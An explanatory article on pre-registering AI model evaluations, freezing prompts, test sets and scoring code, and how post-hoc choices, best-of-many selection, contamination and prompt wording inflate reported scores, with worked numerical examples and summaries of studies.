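# Pre-registration, frozen evaluation materials and the reporting of missed targets in AI model evaluation

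## What does it mean to pre-register an evaluation and freeze its materials?

Pre-registration means writing down, before a study's results exist, what the study will measure, how, and what will count as success. The plan is dated so that readers can later check the results against it. Medical researchers have pre-registered clinical trials for more than two decades, psychologists adopted the practice in the 2010s, and machine-learning researchers began to propose it around 2020.

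In AI the study is usually an evaluation, in which someone gives a model a set of tasks, scores the answers and makes a claim about what the model can do. Freezing an evaluation's materials means fixing the tasks, the instructions and the scoring method at a stated time. The team may still change something after the freeze, but it has to record the change as a deviation, with the date, the reason and what the team had already seen.

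### A worked example

Suppose a team wants a small language model that answers questions about medical coding, which is the matching of diagnoses and procedures to the standard codes that insurers and statisticians use. The team finetunes an existing model by training its weights (the numbers that determine its output) further on a few thousand solved coding questions. The team then wants to say that the model improved.

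The evaluation set is the questions the team uses to score the model. A careful team splits its questions into a development set, which it may look at and tune against while it works, and a held-out set, which it keeps out of training and tuning and scores only for the final claim. The team gives the model each question in a prompt, which also contains instructions for the task and the answer format. The prompt is part of the harness, which is everything around the model that affects its score. The harness also includes the sampling settings, the limit on answer length, the rule for retrying failed calls, and the code that extracts the answer from the reply.

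A short program can mark a question that has one correct code. If the question asks for a justification, the team needs a judge, a second language model that grades the first model's answers. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language test of models against professional codes of ethics, defines a judge as a model together with its prompt template and a declared list of fields. By that definition, rewording the grading instructions creates a new judge, even if the underlying model is the same.

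To say that its finetuned model "improved", the team also needs a baseline and a target. The obvious baseline here is the same model before finetuning, run through the same harness. The target is a result stated in advance, with its measure, its threshold and a rule for deciding whether the model reached it.

The work starts with a pilot. On the development set the team tries out prompts, discovers that the model sometimes replies with the name of a disease instead of its code, and repairs the program that reads the answers. Then it writes the plan, with three targets in it, and freezes the plan along with the prompt, the held-out questions, the judge and the scoring code. Only now does it train the final model. It runs that model and the baseline on the held-out questions once, and it reports all three targets. With invented numbers, the report might look like this:

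| Registered target | Threshold | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out coding questions, compared with the baseline | at least 8 points higher | 9.4 points higher | met |
| Share of replies containing a code that does not exist | at most 2% | 1.2% | met |
| Accuracy on general medical questions, compared with the baseline | at most 2 points lower | 3.6 points lower | missed |

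Without the plan, the team could have announced only the 9.4-point gain. The announcement would have been accurate, but readers would not have known that the team had also tested general medical knowledge and found a loss.

Some teams freeze their materials later, after training but before scoring. This still keeps the final scores from influencing the choice of test, but it protects less than freezing earlier, because a team that has seen its development scores has a fair idea of which targets it is likely to meet.

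### Confirmatory and exploratory results

A result is confirmatory if it comes from a test that the plan specified, and exploratory if somebody chose the analysis after seeing results. Suppose the team reads the scored answers and notices that the finetuned model did strikingly well on heart disease. The improvement may be real, but it could also be chance. If the questions cover twenty specialties, finetuning made no real difference in any of them, and the team runs an independent test on each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team therefore has a good reason to test the heart disease result, but it needs new data to do so.

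The team should still publish a finding from an unregistered analysis, labelled as unregistered, because another team can then register it as a target and test it on fresh questions. The *Registered Reports Guidelines*, which journals use for studies they review in advance, allow authors "complete flexibility" to add unregistered analyses. In PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, Hilda Bastian quotes the psychologist Moin Syed, who heard speakers at a 2024 Royal Society workshop claim that pre-registration forbids exploration. Syed calls that claim simply false.

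*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the temptation to try one language model or setting after another until the desired finding turns up. The researchers ran 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models as a pilot, registered the full protocol on 25 March 2026, and then waited for new models to come out. Six eligible models were released. The researchers treat only the first, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test and label the other five exploratory follow-ups, although the protocol was the same.

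### From clinical trials to psychology

A drug trial measures many things, such as deaths, strokes, blood pressure and days in hospital. If investigators can choose which result to emphasize after the trial, they will often find a favourable one. Registration removes that choice by making them name the main outcome in advance. A 1997 American law created the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, where investigators must state a trial's purpose, design and eligibility criteria, its primary outcome, which is the measure by which they will judge the treatment, and its secondary outcomes (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*). In the years after 2001, many major journals began to refuse trials that had not been registered in advance. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration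 for Experiments with AI Agents*).

Bastian stresses that a register this full also lets outsiders count the planned trials whose results never appeared. Few evaluations of language models have been pre-registered so far, so outsiders cannot yet make the same count for them.

Psychologists took up pre-registration after embarrassing problems with research in their field. A leading journal published experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show people sensing the future. According to *Study preregistration*, critics blamed questionable research practices, such as running many analyses and inventing the hypothesis afterwards, and then noticed that much of mainstream psychology used the same methods. In 2015, a large collaboration repeated published psychology experiments. Vaccaro reports that 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repetitions.

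Psychologists responded partly with ordinary pre-registration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan on a website, and partly with a stricter format called the registered report. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the study begins and promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided the researchers keep to the plan. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) date the proposal to 2012, but Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, found that the parapsychologist Martin Johnson had started something very similar at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s.

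### Two well-known comparisons

Kaplan and Irvin found that large cardiovascular trials showed a significant benefit less often after investigators began registering them before publication. They examined 55 trials of drugs or dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012, which were all those that had direct costs above $500,000 a year and met their other criteria. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered before publication, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, all of which had been registered before publication, 2 (8%) did.

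Registration is a plausible cause because 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If the investigators had been free to present one of those measures as the main result, the later period might have looked much like the earlier one.

But dividing this sample by date gives the same two groups as dividing it by registration, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, such as a change in the use of placebos, because the share of trials that compared the treatment with a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become much more involved in designing and running its trials. Kaplan and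 Irvin say that their design does not permit a causal conclusion.

The difference is starker in psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in the field by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers, found by searching 633 journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The paper's preprint partly addresses the possibility that registered reports simply include many repetitions of shaky old findings by excluding direct replications, which gives figures of 96% and 50%.

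Researchers chose the format for these studies themselves. Those with a risky idea may prefer a journal that promises publication in advance, and those who expect a spectacular result may prefer a journal that does not offer registered reports. A registered report also combines a fixed plan, early criticism of the design and guaranteed publication, and the comparison cannot show which of these caused the difference.

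A later study suggests that the fixed plan alone may do less than people hoped. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded registered reports and paired 193 psychology studies that had an ordinary pre-registration with 193 unregistered studies on related topics from the same years. The average share of positive results was 0.69 in the registered studies and 0.68 in the others. The registered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 against 116) and more often justified their sample size with a calculation. Researchers had again chosen for themselves whether to register, so the comparison can't establish whether pre-registration affects the share of positive results. The study also counted results differently from Scheel and colleagues, who scored one result per paper rather than many and counted partial support as positive.

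A team that finetunes an AI model seldom has a journal's promise to publish regardless of the results. It writes its own plan and decides whether to publish, so its work resembles the studies in the matched comparison much more than the registered reports.

### Into machine learning

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) made the first detailed proposal for pre-registration in natural language processing (NLP), the computer processing of human language, in *Preregistering NLP Research*. They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and found only four papers that mentioned pre-registration. Psychologists can register a plan before any data exist, whereas NLP researchers typically work with test sets that have been public for years. Van Miltenburg and colleagues therefore separated the datasets from the model's outputs and from human judgements of those outputs. They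 argued that a plan is still useful if the test set is public but researchers have not yet run the system on it. On their draft form, researchers therefore report how familiar they already are with the dataset and how far that has shaped their hypotheses, as well as their measures, settings and data splits. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) later discussed whether the field should make pre-registration compulsory.

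Machine learning already had a safeguard in the held-out test set, which researchers are supposed to use only once. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is not enough, because researchers can still choose what to score. The paper cites earlier work on predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model can be right nearly 100% of the time about whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, largely because few posts do, but it accounts for only about 35% of the variation when predicting the number of re-posts. A researcher who tried both tasks could publish the first result as a great success without misusing the test set.

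Their remedy is a two-part form. Before training, researchers fill in part A, which covers the question, the outcome, how they will build the training and test data, the measure of success, and the baselines. After training and before testing, they fill in part B, which covers the final method and its settings, whether anyone has already looked at the test data, and whatever has changed since part A. For a finetuned model, the targets and the held-out set belong in part A, and the exact version of the weights that the team will score belongs in part B.

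Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six PhD students, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. One student registered a way of filling in missing values, later thought of a better one, and kept to the plan. Five of the six saw value in the procedure. But when asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three described steps that involved going back to the test data, which the form is meant to prevent. With six students and no comparison group, the study can show how people use the form, but not whether it makes results more accurate.

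Experiments with language models involve choices that neither proposal had listed. Vaccaro's template, written for experiments that treat AI models as participants, asks for the exact model version, the prompts word for word, the limit on retries, how refusals are handled and, if a model does the grading, that model's version and prompt. It also asks how many prompts the researcher tried before settling on one, because another round with a language model takes seconds and pennies, rather than the weeks and money needed for human subjects, so little stops a researcher from searching until something works.

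By 2026 teams were pre-registering evaluations, but they did not all mean the same thing by "pre-registration". *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what models leave out of medical answers, filed its plan with the Open Science Framework, an outside registry, before the second phase of data collection. Its published appendix compares each registered test with the one actually run and reports that one registered check never took place. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), which studied whether clearer grading instructions bring AI judges closer to human ones, relied on a tag in the project's own version-control system and calls this self-registration. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked predictions, pass marks, prompts and judging scripts into one file for each imaginary physics, and did not allow the file to be edited even if someone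 found a mistake in it.

Others applied the practice to training. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tests whether small code-writing models can learn to repair their own errors, and registers its prompting and finetuning experiments as separate families of tests. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of training models to reply in the user's own variety of a language, froze its plan on 1 October 2026 and released a log of deviations that includes details as small as using 287 requests instead of 300. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which reports four studies around a model tuned for questions about longevity, probably has the most exacting plan of the group. For the fourth study, the plan fixes the wording that follows each question, the program that reads the answers, the graphics card and its driver. The researchers allowed themselves one change of card before the first replication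 call, which they made, and any later change would have stopped the run.

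## What goes wrong when the evaluation is chosen after the results are seen?

A team that finetunes a model usually ends up with several candidates. It saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, at different points in training, repeats the training with other random seeds, and tries more than one prompt. The team then publishes the combination that scores highest on the evaluation set, along with its score. The team has reported that score accurately, but the model would probably do worse on new questions, because the combination scored highest partly by luck.

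### The best of twenty

If a team scores twenty equally good variants of a model, each on its own fresh draw of 500 questions, the scores will differ because some draws are easier than others. If each variant would get 70% right on an endless supply of questions, the standard error of its score, which measures how far the score typically strays from that true accuracy, is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or 2.05 percentage points.

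The highest of twenty independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. Here that is 3.8 points, so the team can expect its best variant to score about 73.8%. If the team tests the same variant again on 500 new questions, it can expect a score of 70%.

A significance test doesn't help if the team treats the winner as the only variant it tried. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, any score above about 73.4% counts as a significant improvement on 70%. As with the twenty medical specialties, the chance of at least one false alarm among the twenty variants is 64%.

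Much of the inflation appears after trying only a few variants. The expected inflation is 2.1 points with four variants and 3.6 with sixteen. Adding questions reduces it slowly, and the team would need four times as many, or 2,000 per variant, to halve it.

Most teams score all their variants on one shared set of questions, which makes the errors correlated and the inflation smaller. If the 500 questions are easy, every variant benefits and none gets ahead of the others. Only luck that differs between variants can produce a false winner. If half of the error variance is shared by all twenty variants, the expected inflation falls from 3.8 to 2.7 points, and the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 64% to about 34%.

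It is plausible that about half of the error variance in measured gains is specific to the individual candidate. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied models that rewrite their own instructions. When they compared several rewrites with the instruction in use, 44% to 60% of the error variance in the measured gains was specific to the individual rewrite.

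Real variants usually differ in quality, so it makes sense to choose the highest scorer. Suppose the true accuracies of the twenty also vary, with a standard deviation of 2.05 points, and the errors are again independent. On average, the top scorer will be 5.4 points above the group's mean, and half of that lead will reflect higher true accuracy. The team should use that model but shouldn't report 5.4 points as the size of the improvement.

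Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish which candidate looked best on the questions used in the search from how well the search procedure's chosen candidate will do on new questions. Teams tend to confuse the two. To estimate the second, they freeze the shortlist of candidates when the search ends and repeatedly split a separate pool of questions in two. In each split, they use one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets and the other to score the result.

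### Other choices that move a score

A team can also leave the model alone and change how it is evaluated. Suppose the medical coding model gets 350 of 500 held-out questions right, or 70%. The table shows four changes the team might make after seeing that result, again with invented numbers.

| Choice | What the team does | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable replies | Drops 30 replies in which the program found no code, instead of marking them wrong | 350 of 470, or 74.5% |
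| Retries | Asks those 30 questions again and gets 20 right answers | 370 of 500, or 74.0% |
| Subset | Removes 60 questions as ambiguous, of which the model had answered 18 correctly | 332 of 440, or 75.5% |
| Metric | Also accepts 55 answers that name the right group of diagnoses but the wrong code | 405 of 500, or 81.0% |

Each of these choices can be reasonably defended. Ambiguous questions do make a test less reliable, and a user who got an unreadable reply would probably ask again. But a team that has seen the scores is more likely to look for ambiguity in the questions its model got wrong, and it has little reason to look for a stricter metric.

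An improvement is a difference between two scores, so a weak baseline inflates it as well. Suppose the original model gets 62% under a token limit that often cuts it off before it answers, and 68% under a higher limit. If the finetuned model gets 70%, its gain is 8 points over the first baseline and 2 over the second. The team may have handicapped the original model unintentionally, by spending three weeks on the finetuned model's settings and an afternoon on the baseline's. *What Does a Harness Repair?* began with a similar case, in which the apparent gain from a harness search around a finetuned model came from answers that the starting configuration had left unreadable.

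When a judge model grades the answers, the team can try several versions of the grading instructions and keep the one that gives its finetuned model the largest lead. It can also switch to a different judge model, again without changing the finetuned model.

Information about the test can also leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination. Finetuned models are at risk because teams often have another model write their training examples, and that model may have been exposed to the test questions. If 50 of the 500 held-out questions have close copies in the training data, and the finetuned model gets all 50 right instead of the 35 it would otherwise manage, its score rises from 70% to 73%. A frozen plan does not prevent this, because it can happen even if nobody changes the evaluation after seeing the results.

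Contamination is easy to miss. Hu and Tang kept their held-out questions apart by identification number, but later found that 12 of them also appeared word for word in the pool they drew their other questions from. At most two affected any one run, and removing all 12 did not change the main conclusions.

Finally, a team with accurate scores can still mislead readers in the write-up. It can leave out the benchmark on which the model got worse, give the result of a single run without a margin of error, or claim that the model "understands medicine" because it matches codes well.

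### How the choices multiply

Vaccaro lists 31 such choices, which psychologists call researcher degrees of freedom, and sorts them into seven groups, from model selection to reporting. Most also apply to a finetuned model. They include the choice between a finetuned and a base model, the number of tokens each condition may use, the worked examples in the prompt, the rule for refusals, how scores are averaged, and unreported pilot studies.

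The choices combine. Three checkpoints, four prompts, two rules for unreadable replies and two metrics already give 48 scores, all of them defensible.

To show how far results can spread, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number mentioned beforehand. She crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the right answer, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 combinations. On her index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates move away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher who reported only some of the combinations could have claimed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

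Some of that spread is probably genuine, since nine models and five questions need not all show the same bias. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor. Her results show how much room researchers have to choose, but not how often they take advantage of it.

Her proposed template closes each of these loopholes. For a model with public weights, the researcher records a hash of the exact checkpoint (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file does) and any compression applied to the weights. For a model accessed over the internet, the researcher records the date, because providers can change a model without renaming it. To show that a finding holds across prompts or models, the researcher has to list all of them beforehand and report on all of them afterwards. Success on all three registered models is much better evidence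 than success on three out of six when the other three go unreported.

The template allows plans that depend on a pilot, as long as researchers state the rule first. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher will lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy falls below 20% and switch to harder questions if it exceeds 90%. Researchers also attest that they have not yet begun to collect data. They could still lie, but would find it harder to make a false claim without noticing.

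Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in pre-registration when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds", and replies that the low cost makes the need greater. She also considers the view that publishing the code is enough. Published code lets others repeat the final run, but it usually omits the prompts that the team tried and dropped. Outsiders sometimes run alternatives of their own, but they have to pay for the computing and guess which alternatives matter.

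### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best-known dispute over picking a winner after seeing the results concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. The site uses a statistical model to turn the votes into a score for each AI model, and AI companies advertise their place in the ranking.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many unreleased variants under anonymous labels and did not have to publish the scores. For January to March 2025, they identified 27 such variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They counted another 16 from Meta on the separate leaderboard for models that handle images. According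 to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which took second place.

Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained by choosing and had to estimate the effect by simulation. A summary box in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Arena replied that the size of the effect depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

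The researchers also ran a small experiment on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

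Arena objected that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when the differences are only noise. The margins were roughly 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score a little over 20 points too high. With more votes for each copy, this overstatement would shrink towards Arena's estimate.

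Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena is right about one important point. New votes keep coming in after a model's release, and because the company did not use those votes to choose the model, they gradually reduce the effect of luck on the original score. Scores on a fixed set of benchmark questions are not corrected in this way.

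Arena has since written part of this into its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy (last updated on 30 April 2026), still allows companies to test several unreleased variants, whose scores Arena shares privately with the company. The score of a model tested this way stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time.

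### Sixteen questions or 256

Hu and Tang could measure what Singh and colleagues had to simulate, because they scored every winner a second time. In their loop, a language model reads its current instructions and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions of the instructions. The loop scores the new versions on a small selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. All 20 rounds use the same selection set. The researchers then scored the final instructions on 600 questions that the loop had never used.

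The researchers fixed the design and five hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished, and list this as a deviation from the plan. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, sorted questions by the type of answer sought (TREC), sorted bank customers' messages by subject (Banking77) and solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

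| Task and model size | Overstatement, 16 questions | Overstatement, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The overstatement is the final score on the selection set minus accuracy on the 600 held-out questions. The real gain is the improvement over the original instructions on those 600 questions. The most awkward result is for Banking77, where the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points with 16 selection questions while the model became, if anything, slightly worse. The difference in overstatement between the small and large sets was statistically significant in the other three rows but narrowly missed significance for Banking77 (p = 0.058).

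Part of the overstatement comes from a single round of picking the best of four. In a later, unplanned analysis, Hu and Tang found that rewrites the loop had accepted in its first round, using 16 questions, overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average. A formula based on the same reasoning as the twenty variants predicted 9.0. The formula was much less accurate on some individual tasks, such as Banking77, where it predicted 7.0 points and the actual figure was 12.9. The overstatement grew in further rounds as the loop kept choosing with the same 16 questions.

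More cautious rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final models. In one version, the loop chose a rewrite using half of the selection set and kept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, the final models scored on average 1.6 points lower than under the simple rule of keeping whatever scores best, a difference that could easily be chance. The simple rule may therefore be a good way to build a model, even though it gives a very poor estimate of how good the model is.

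The problem also appeared in GEPA, a published tool that improves prompts by having a model reflect on failures. Hu and Tang ran it with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and 16 validation questions. On TREC, the apparent gain was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2, which was indistinguishable from zero given the margin of error. With 256 validation questions, the apparent and real gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's developers reported their results on separate test sets, so these figures do not undermine their published claims.

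All of these experiments changed a model's instructions but not its weights, and used tasks whose answers a program could mark. Checkpoints from one training run may be more alike than four rewritten prompts, which would make the inflation smaller. A noisy judge would increase the inflation.

Hu and Tang also tested a remedy in which they scored only the first and the latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 questions uses to score its candidates. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average real gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so 64 questions are too few to measure an improvement of that size reliably. For gains of a few points, Hu and Tang estimate that a team needs a few hundred unused questions.

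## How are prompts, evaluation sets and scoring code frozen?

Two people can test the same model on the same held-out questions and still get quite different scores if they use different prompts, length limits or code for reading the answers, so these need to be frozen along with the questions.

### What has to be fixed

| Material | What the team fixes | What it could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
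| Questions and answers | The files, including every answer that counts as correct | Correct only the mistakes in the answer key that hurt its model |
| System and task prompts | The exact text and chat format | Reword until its model has the largest lead |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Which ones, how many and in what order | Pick examples that resemble the test questions |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seeds, software or provider | Try several temperatures and report the best |
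| Token limit | One limit for both models | Cut off whichever model writes longer answers |
| Answer-reading code | The program and its version | Accept more answer formats from one model |
| Exclusions and retries | Which replies do not count, and how often to ask again | Treat wrong answers as technical failures |
| Number of runs | Runs per question and how to combine them | Keep running until the average looks good |
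| Final checkpoint | The rule for choosing it | Score several on the held-out set and keep the winner |

If a language model grades the answers, the judge belongs on the list too.

A saved settings file may not match what the software does. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested AI agents that could change a company's database. The logs show a limit of 16,384 tokens, but the software never used that setting, and the models ran with a limit of 4,096. The same software reran a whole task up to five times after an error, each time with a new random seed, and kept the last attempt. A plan that specified one run per task would therefore have been wrong without anyone noticing. Khurdi switched the reruns off, searched the code for similar problems, and listed 76 places where the code caught, retried or dropped an error. A team should freeze the code as well as the settings, and use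 the development set to check what reaches the model.

The code that reads a model's answers can affect its score as much as training does. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of finetuned models from the Allen Institute for AI. On MATH, a set of competition problems, models often ignored the required answer format. Accepting three formats instead of one raised some scores by up to 10 points. Code that accepts only one format can also exaggerate the gain from finetuning, because the finetuned model may have learned that format from its training data while the original model has not.

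Before training, a team can write down how it will choose its final checkpoint. Without a rule, it can choose whichever checkpoint has the most impressive result. For the smallest Tülu 3 model, Lambert and colleagues scored checkpoints every 100 steps and chose by overall performance on MATH and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Some of their runs reached 89.4% on school mathematics problems, compared with 87.6% for the model they released, but tended to do worse on other tests.

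### Before training or before scoring

A freeze after training keeps the final scores out of the choice of test, but by then the team knows its model well.

Suppose the finetuned medical coding model gets 80% of common codes right and 50% of rare ones, while the original model gets 65% and 50%. On a held-out set with two common codes for every rare one, the finetuned model scores 70%, a gain of 10 points. On a set where nine questions in ten are about common codes, it scores 77%, a gain of 13.5 points. The team could choose the second set after seeing only development scores, and defend the choice by saying that medical coders mostly deal with common codes. To rule out fitting the evaluation to the model's strengths in this way, the team has to freeze it before training.

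The drawback of freezing early is that nobody knows yet how the finetuned model will format its answers. A small trial training run, scored on the development set, will expose most of the problems. With the two-part form that Hofman and colleagues proposed, a team can use both freeze points, putting the prompts, code and checkpoint rule in the first part.

### When the trainers know the test

An evaluation set that the team freezes before training can accidentally leak into the training data, as the Allen Institute found with an earlier version of Tülu. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reports that a public dataset used to train some of the models contained prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the evaluation benchmarks. The paper therefore omits TruthfulQA results from comparisons that include those models.

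The usual remedy is an overlap check. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes one for a model finetuned for cybersecurity. The developers looked for runs of eight consecutive tokens that appeared in both a benchmark question and the training data, and flagged the question if more than half of its tokens matched. They then compared numerical representations of meaning to find paraphrases.

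Paraphrased or translated benchmark questions are hard to find in training data. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's researchers checked their post-training data against 30 benchmarks, using two similarity measures to find possible matches and a language model to verify them. The 20,671 samples they removed were only about 0.09% of the data but matched 6% of all the benchmark questions.

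A team can instead remove the overlapping test items. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) required documents that a model had never seen, so the researchers searched 8.3 tebibytes of the model's earlier training data and replaced 156 candidate documents before starting their own training. The search could find only verbatim overlaps of at least 40 words. A team should remove overlapping items before the freeze, because removing them later changes the test.

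No overlap check will catch a trainer who has read the held-out questions, noticed that many concern kidney disease, and written more training examples about kidneys. Keeping the questions from the people who train the model prevents this. A custodian, who could be a colleague outside the project, holds the questions, receives the finished weights, runs the frozen code and returns the scores.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, give the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition software on images it keeps from the vendors, often even after the test. But if a language model runs on a company's servers, every question has to go to the company, which may log it. A custodian who has the weights can avoid this by running the model locally.

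Keeping the questions secret also requires trust in whoever runs the benchmark, and a private company that runs one may have paying clients among the developers it ranks. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions secret but publishing what the test measures and the evidence for that claim. The team can also publish a hash of the sealed question file when freezing it, so it can later show that the questions did not change.

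Alternatively, the team can freeze a procedure and write the questions after training. For the coding model, it might commit to having two named coders write 500 questions from next month's patient records, following fixed instructions. Forecasting questions are a stricter version of this, because nobody knows the answers at the time of the freeze. Truong and colleagues recall an early test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming contest problems and none of ten recent ones. They take this as a sign of memorization, although with so few problems, the recent ones may have been harder. Any new set of questions could be harder than the old one, so the team should run the baseline on it as well.

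### How much the wording matters

Older models could be extremely sensitive to their prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 measurement in which the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat gave scores 45 points apart. In another 2024 study of 20 models and 39 tasks, paraphrasing the instructions changed the ranking of the models.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Much of the variation in scores across prompts came from grading methods that failed to recognize correct answers worded unexpectedly. The paper concluded that modern models cope with different prompts better than researchers had believed.

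Searching for a better prompt can still change scores substantially. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), automatic prompt optimization raised test accuracy in seven of nine configurations, by as much as 26.3 points. Many individual answers can also change while the average barely moves. On a legal test about hearsay, the number of correct answers changed by one, but between 13 and 17 answers switched between right and wrong.

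Such a search can rephrase the instructions and also add advice or examples, so these results show how far a determined team could move a score. A casual change of wording will usually move it less.

Consistent results from repeated runs of one prompt don't show that a reworded prompt would give similar results. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested models on choosing 20 genes from a list, using two prompts with nearly the same meaning. Some models chose largely different genes for the two prompts, even when repeated runs of each prompt gave very similar results.

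### A fair prompt for two models

If the team freezes a single prompt, it may favour either the original model or the finetuned one. Suppose the team has two reasonable candidates, with these invented scores:

| Prompt | Original model | Finetuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The format of the training data | 58% | 72% | 14 points |
| An older prompt with five worked examples | 66% | 70% | 4 points |

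The finetuned model was trained on thousands of questions in the first format, and the original model on none. The worked examples in the second prompt show the original model what kind of answer to give, which the finetuned model has already learned. The finetuned model may also do slightly worse with the second prompt because its wording is unfamiliar. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions consistently do worse with valid phrasings that were not in their training data.

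One solution is for the team to write a panel of perhaps ten prompts before training, run both models on all of them, and report the average gain and the range. With the two prompts above, the average gain is 9 points. The other solution is for the team to make the same number of attempts to find a good prompt for each model on the development set. If those attempts found the best prompt for each model, the comparison would be 72% against 66%, a gain of 6 points.

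The right choice depends on who will use the model. A panel suits a model for the public, since people will phrase their questions differently. Equal tuning suits a company that will optimize the prompt for whichever model it deploys. The team needs to register its choice before seeing the results, because otherwise it could look at gains of 14, 9, 6 and 4 points and then decide which comparison was fair.

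Tuning the prompts for every model often changes how the models rank. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that rankings before and after tuning had an average correlation below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested six models with the default prompts from HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, and with more structured prompts. The best structured prompt changed the ranking on five of seven benchmarks, partly because smaller open models gained more from it than o3 Mini did.

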